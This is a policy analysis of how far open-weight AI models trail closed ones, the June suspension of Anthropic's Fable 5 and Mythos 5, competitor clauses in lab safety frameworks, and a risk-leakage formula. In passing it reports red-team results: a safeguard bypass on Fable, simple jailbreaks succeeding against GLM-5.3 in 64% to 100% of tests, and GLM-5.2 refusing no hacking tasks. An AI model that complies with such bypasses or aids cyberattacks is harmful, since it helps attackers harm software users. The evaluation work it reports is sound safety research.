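A customer will switch more readily if the alternative is nearly as good. Most estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models measure the time between the best open-weight model and the first closed model that reached its score. Raschka and Epoch AI each did this with a general index that combines many tests. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, as does Barry's estimate.

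| Estimate (2026) | Skills compared | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General | Best at the time | 4 |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Best at the time | 4.4 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Simulated attack on a company | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
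| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Raschka's figure depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368 at that point. The gap at release also varies by model. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

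Barry's estimate uses an index of cybersecurity tests on which GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the gap could plausibly be a month longer or shorter.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. It did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, where it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat.

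A later study suggests the gap then stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, almost five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, possibly because developers train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. The three-month estimate could therefore be too low.

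How much a few months matter depends on the customer's work. Mozilla finds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of under eight hours, while closed models have the advantage on tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open-weight models can easily handle Airbnb's support summaries, but apparently not Epoch AI's own work. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which researchers gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work. The leading closed models did best on coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

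Regulated developers therefore seem fairly unlikely to lose their most demanding customers to outside competitors, but more vulnerable to losing the rest. They already offer those other customers their own cheaper models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol.

### What a 30-day delay costs

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model 93 days before an open-weight rival matches it. If Anthropic waits 30 days for a government review before releasing the model, the time it is available without an open-weight equal shrinks from 93 days to 63, a loss of 32%.

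A 30-day wait would use up a larger share of a shorter lead. It would take 47% of the 64-day lead at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, but about 15% of a six-and-a-half-month lead, as in cybersecurity. Because every model would wait the same 30 days, the lead would shrink by a month once, not by another month with each new model. But at any given time, the best closed model on sale would be a month older than it would be without the wait.

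This calculation assumes that the rival works independently. A lab that distils Claude can't start until Claude is on sale, so a delay to Claude also delays the copy. If Moonshot depends on American models as heavily as the White House claims, a review would shorten American labs' lead by less than 30 days.

Outside developers sometimes delay releases too. Willison reported the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot published the model's weights 12 days later. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Delaying the weights costs a developer much less than delaying the whole model, because it can sell access in the meantime.

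### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, a government order took Anthropic's two best models off the market while rival models stayed on sale. This is the closest thing so far to an experiment on what happens when a government restricts one developer but not its competitors.

The US order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order's ban on foreign nationals applied even to those who worked for Anthropic.

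The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, by which time more than 100 security experts had asked the government to reverse the order (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). After about two weeks, Anthropic got permission to supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies, according to Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. The department then lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the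 model’s return*). Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe three launches by rivals as responses to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls.

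The order can't have influenced much more than the release's timing and advertising, because nobody trains a model like GLM-5.2 overnight. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, also thinks Z.ai timed the release deliberately, since labs rarely launch models on a Saturday. But Lambert links the timing to a different complaint about Anthropic, that it had put hidden safeguards affecting AI researchers into Fable.

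The evidence about customers is even weaker. Kitson reports that the startup Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese models. All three wanted to cut costs, and Kitson does not suggest that the shutdown made them switch. The defence contractor Palantir did urge its customers to consider open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that depend on American AI, because businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access to Claude without warning or compensation.

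Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage on OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. That growth took well over a year and had other causes, including price, so it doesn't show that the shutdown had an effect, though figures for the weeks before and after 12 June might. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter that began on the day access returned, so the shutdown did no obvious lasting damage to its sales.

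Ordinary safety rules would probably have a different effect. Customers can keep using a model after a 1% price increase, but nobody could use Fable during those 18 days. The order also came without notice or a public explanation, and it cut people off because of their nationality. A company could reasonably conclude from this that it needed a backup for American models, but it wouldn't conclude that from a law requiring Anthropic to publish a safety framework.

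In other ways the episode could understate the danger to a regulated developer. Few customers can have built products on a three-day-old model, and those who had could still use Anthropic's older models. A shutdown a year after launch would have done more harm. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't treat the episode as an argument against regulation. They oppose export controls on AI models but support safety rules at home, noting that China reviews chatbots before launch and still has a fast-moving industry.

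### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

Competition can also weaken developers' safety work even when they keep their customers. Large American labs have written policies for the case where a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

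The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and says Google's own adoption may depend on what the others do.

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

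The reasoning behind these clauses is sound up to a point, because refusing to explain how to attack a power station protects fewer people if anyone can download a model that will. But the clauses also let the least careful capable developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's version limits this by requiring the company to keep stronger safeguards than the rival. That requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the limit then depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk.

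SB 53 may give competitor clauses some legal weight in California. It requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework and to explain any major change within 30 days. A developer whose framework contains such a clause could therefore lower its safeguards without breaking the law if it met the clause's conditions.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and promise to sell a model only if it meets them. They can do less testing if a new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. A recent reference model must itself have gone through a full risk assessment, so a rival's poorly protected model wouldn't qualify.

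Z.ai's GLM-5.3 looks like the case the American policies were written for. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried simple ways of getting round its safeguards and succeeded in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent testers have reported similar weaknesses in the previous model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks.

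OpenAI tightened its safeguards against cyberattacks in November, about two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. One case doesn't prove much, but the feared race to the bottom, in which developers weaken safeguards to compete, had not begun at OpenAI.

### How much leakage a rule can survive

A simple calculation helps show when a partial rule does more harm than good, though it is only an illustration because nobody has measured the quantities in it. In this calculation, the rule cuts the risk of each use that stays with regulated developers by a share r, and a share L of use moves to outside developers. Each use that moves carries k times the risk that regulated use carried before the rule.

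If the total risk was 1 before the rule, afterwards it is:

(1 − L)(1 − r) + Lk

The rule reduces total risk if this is less than 1. When k is at least 1, that means:

L < r / (r + k − 1)

Suppose the rule halves the risk of regulated use (r = 0.5) and outside use is twice as risky as regulated use was before the rule (k = 2). The limit on how much use can move outside before total risk rises is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. If 10% of use moves outside, total risk falls by 35%. If half of it moves, total risk rises by 25%.

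| Cut in risk (r) | Limit on L if k = 2 | Limit on L if k = 5 | Limit on L if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 18% | 9% |

A competitor clause would affect this limit through r, the fraction by which the rule cuts risk. If regulated developers relaxed their safeguards in response to outside models, so that the rule cut risk by 20% instead of 50%, the limit at k = 2 would fall from a third to a sixth.

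The cost of compliance is unlikely to push L over these limits by itself. Even $1 billion a year of safety work would add only about 1.5% to Fable's price. Even if each 1% price increase drove away 5% of use, only about 7% of use would leave. That is well under the limit of one third, although it would be too much if outside use were ten times as risky.

Customers who leave over price are also mostly harmless. When a retailer moves its product descriptions from Claude to Qwen, k is close to 1, and the rule still reduces total risk no matter how many such customers leave. The best argument that partial rules help is that they keep safeguards on the most capable models, while the users who leave are mainly ones who were never dangerous.

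The argument that safeguards backfire is about people who want help with an attack. Safeguards turn them away, so they have the strongest reason to look elsewhere. Suppose 2% of users create 90% of the risk, and half of them leave. Then 1% of use moves, but it carries 45% of the risk. With r = 0.5 and k = 2, total risk rises by 17.5%. L should therefore measure the share of risk that moves, which may be much larger than the share of use.

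Safeguards also drive away defenders, as they did Hugging Face. Counting these users among those who switch to an outside model overstates the added risk, because they use the model to reduce harm. Vetted access programmes can keep some of them with regulated developers.

### How risky outside use is

For someone planning an attack, an outside model is easier to misuse and often cheaper. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack on a company cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the prices of the time, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

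Outside models are also less capable, which reduces k. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. An attacker who needs one of the closed models may fail with GLM-5.2.

Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. The argument was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, with little public evidence of disaster more than a month after its release. Lambert expected attacks to increase faster, but not to become a different kind of problem.

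After a wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert became nervous about the claim but still largely stood by it. One reason for calm is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit.

Neither side can estimate k reliably. The jailbreak tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, but not how much damage they then do. Lambert's evidence does concern damage, but it covers only a month, and victims may take much longer than that to discover or report an attack.

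### Leakage in other industries

Economists have measured leakage in industries where only some companies have to follow a rule, and banking is a fairly close comparison. British regulators can make banks based in Britain hold more capital, but the local branches of foreign banks answer to regulators in their home countries. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when regulators raised the requirements, regulated banks lent less and foreign branches lent more. The extra lending offset about a third of the reduction, so the higher requirements still had most of their intended effect.

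Estimates for climate policy are lower. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined the results of 25 modelling studies. In the models, emissions abroad rose on average by 14% of the amount the policy saved at home, or 6% with a border charge. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined actual trade data and found no evidence of leakage. But carbon prices were low in the years studied, and exposed factories received free permits.

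These percentages are shares of the rule's effect, not of use, so they can't be put directly into the formula. The banking result is a better guide than the climate one because a software team can often switch models in an afternoon, which is much easier than relocating a steelworks.

Unlike the previous two comparisons, the reformulation of OxyContin shows what happens when the riskiest users leave. In August 2010 the drug's maker replaced its pills with a version that was harder to crush and inject. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that many people who misused the drug switched to heroin. Each opioid death that the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the total didn't fall. Most patients, who had never been the main source of the risk, used the new pill as before.

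AI safeguards could have a similar result if attackers found a ready substitute. But heroin was already on sale in 2010, while an open-weight model as good as the best closed one usually arrives months later. Until then, attackers who leave the closed model have to accept a weaker one.

Defenders can use those months. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 was released about five months later. No law required Anthropic to limit access, but a frontier AI mandate could require other developers to do so.

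Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is too late to keep such abilities away from attackers and agrees with Western security agencies that organisations should prepare for them. That is a good reason to fix software quickly, but a head start for defenders still has some value. However, if outside models will match each closed model within four to seven months, safeguards on the closed model will give little protection to a hospital that takes a year to install updates.
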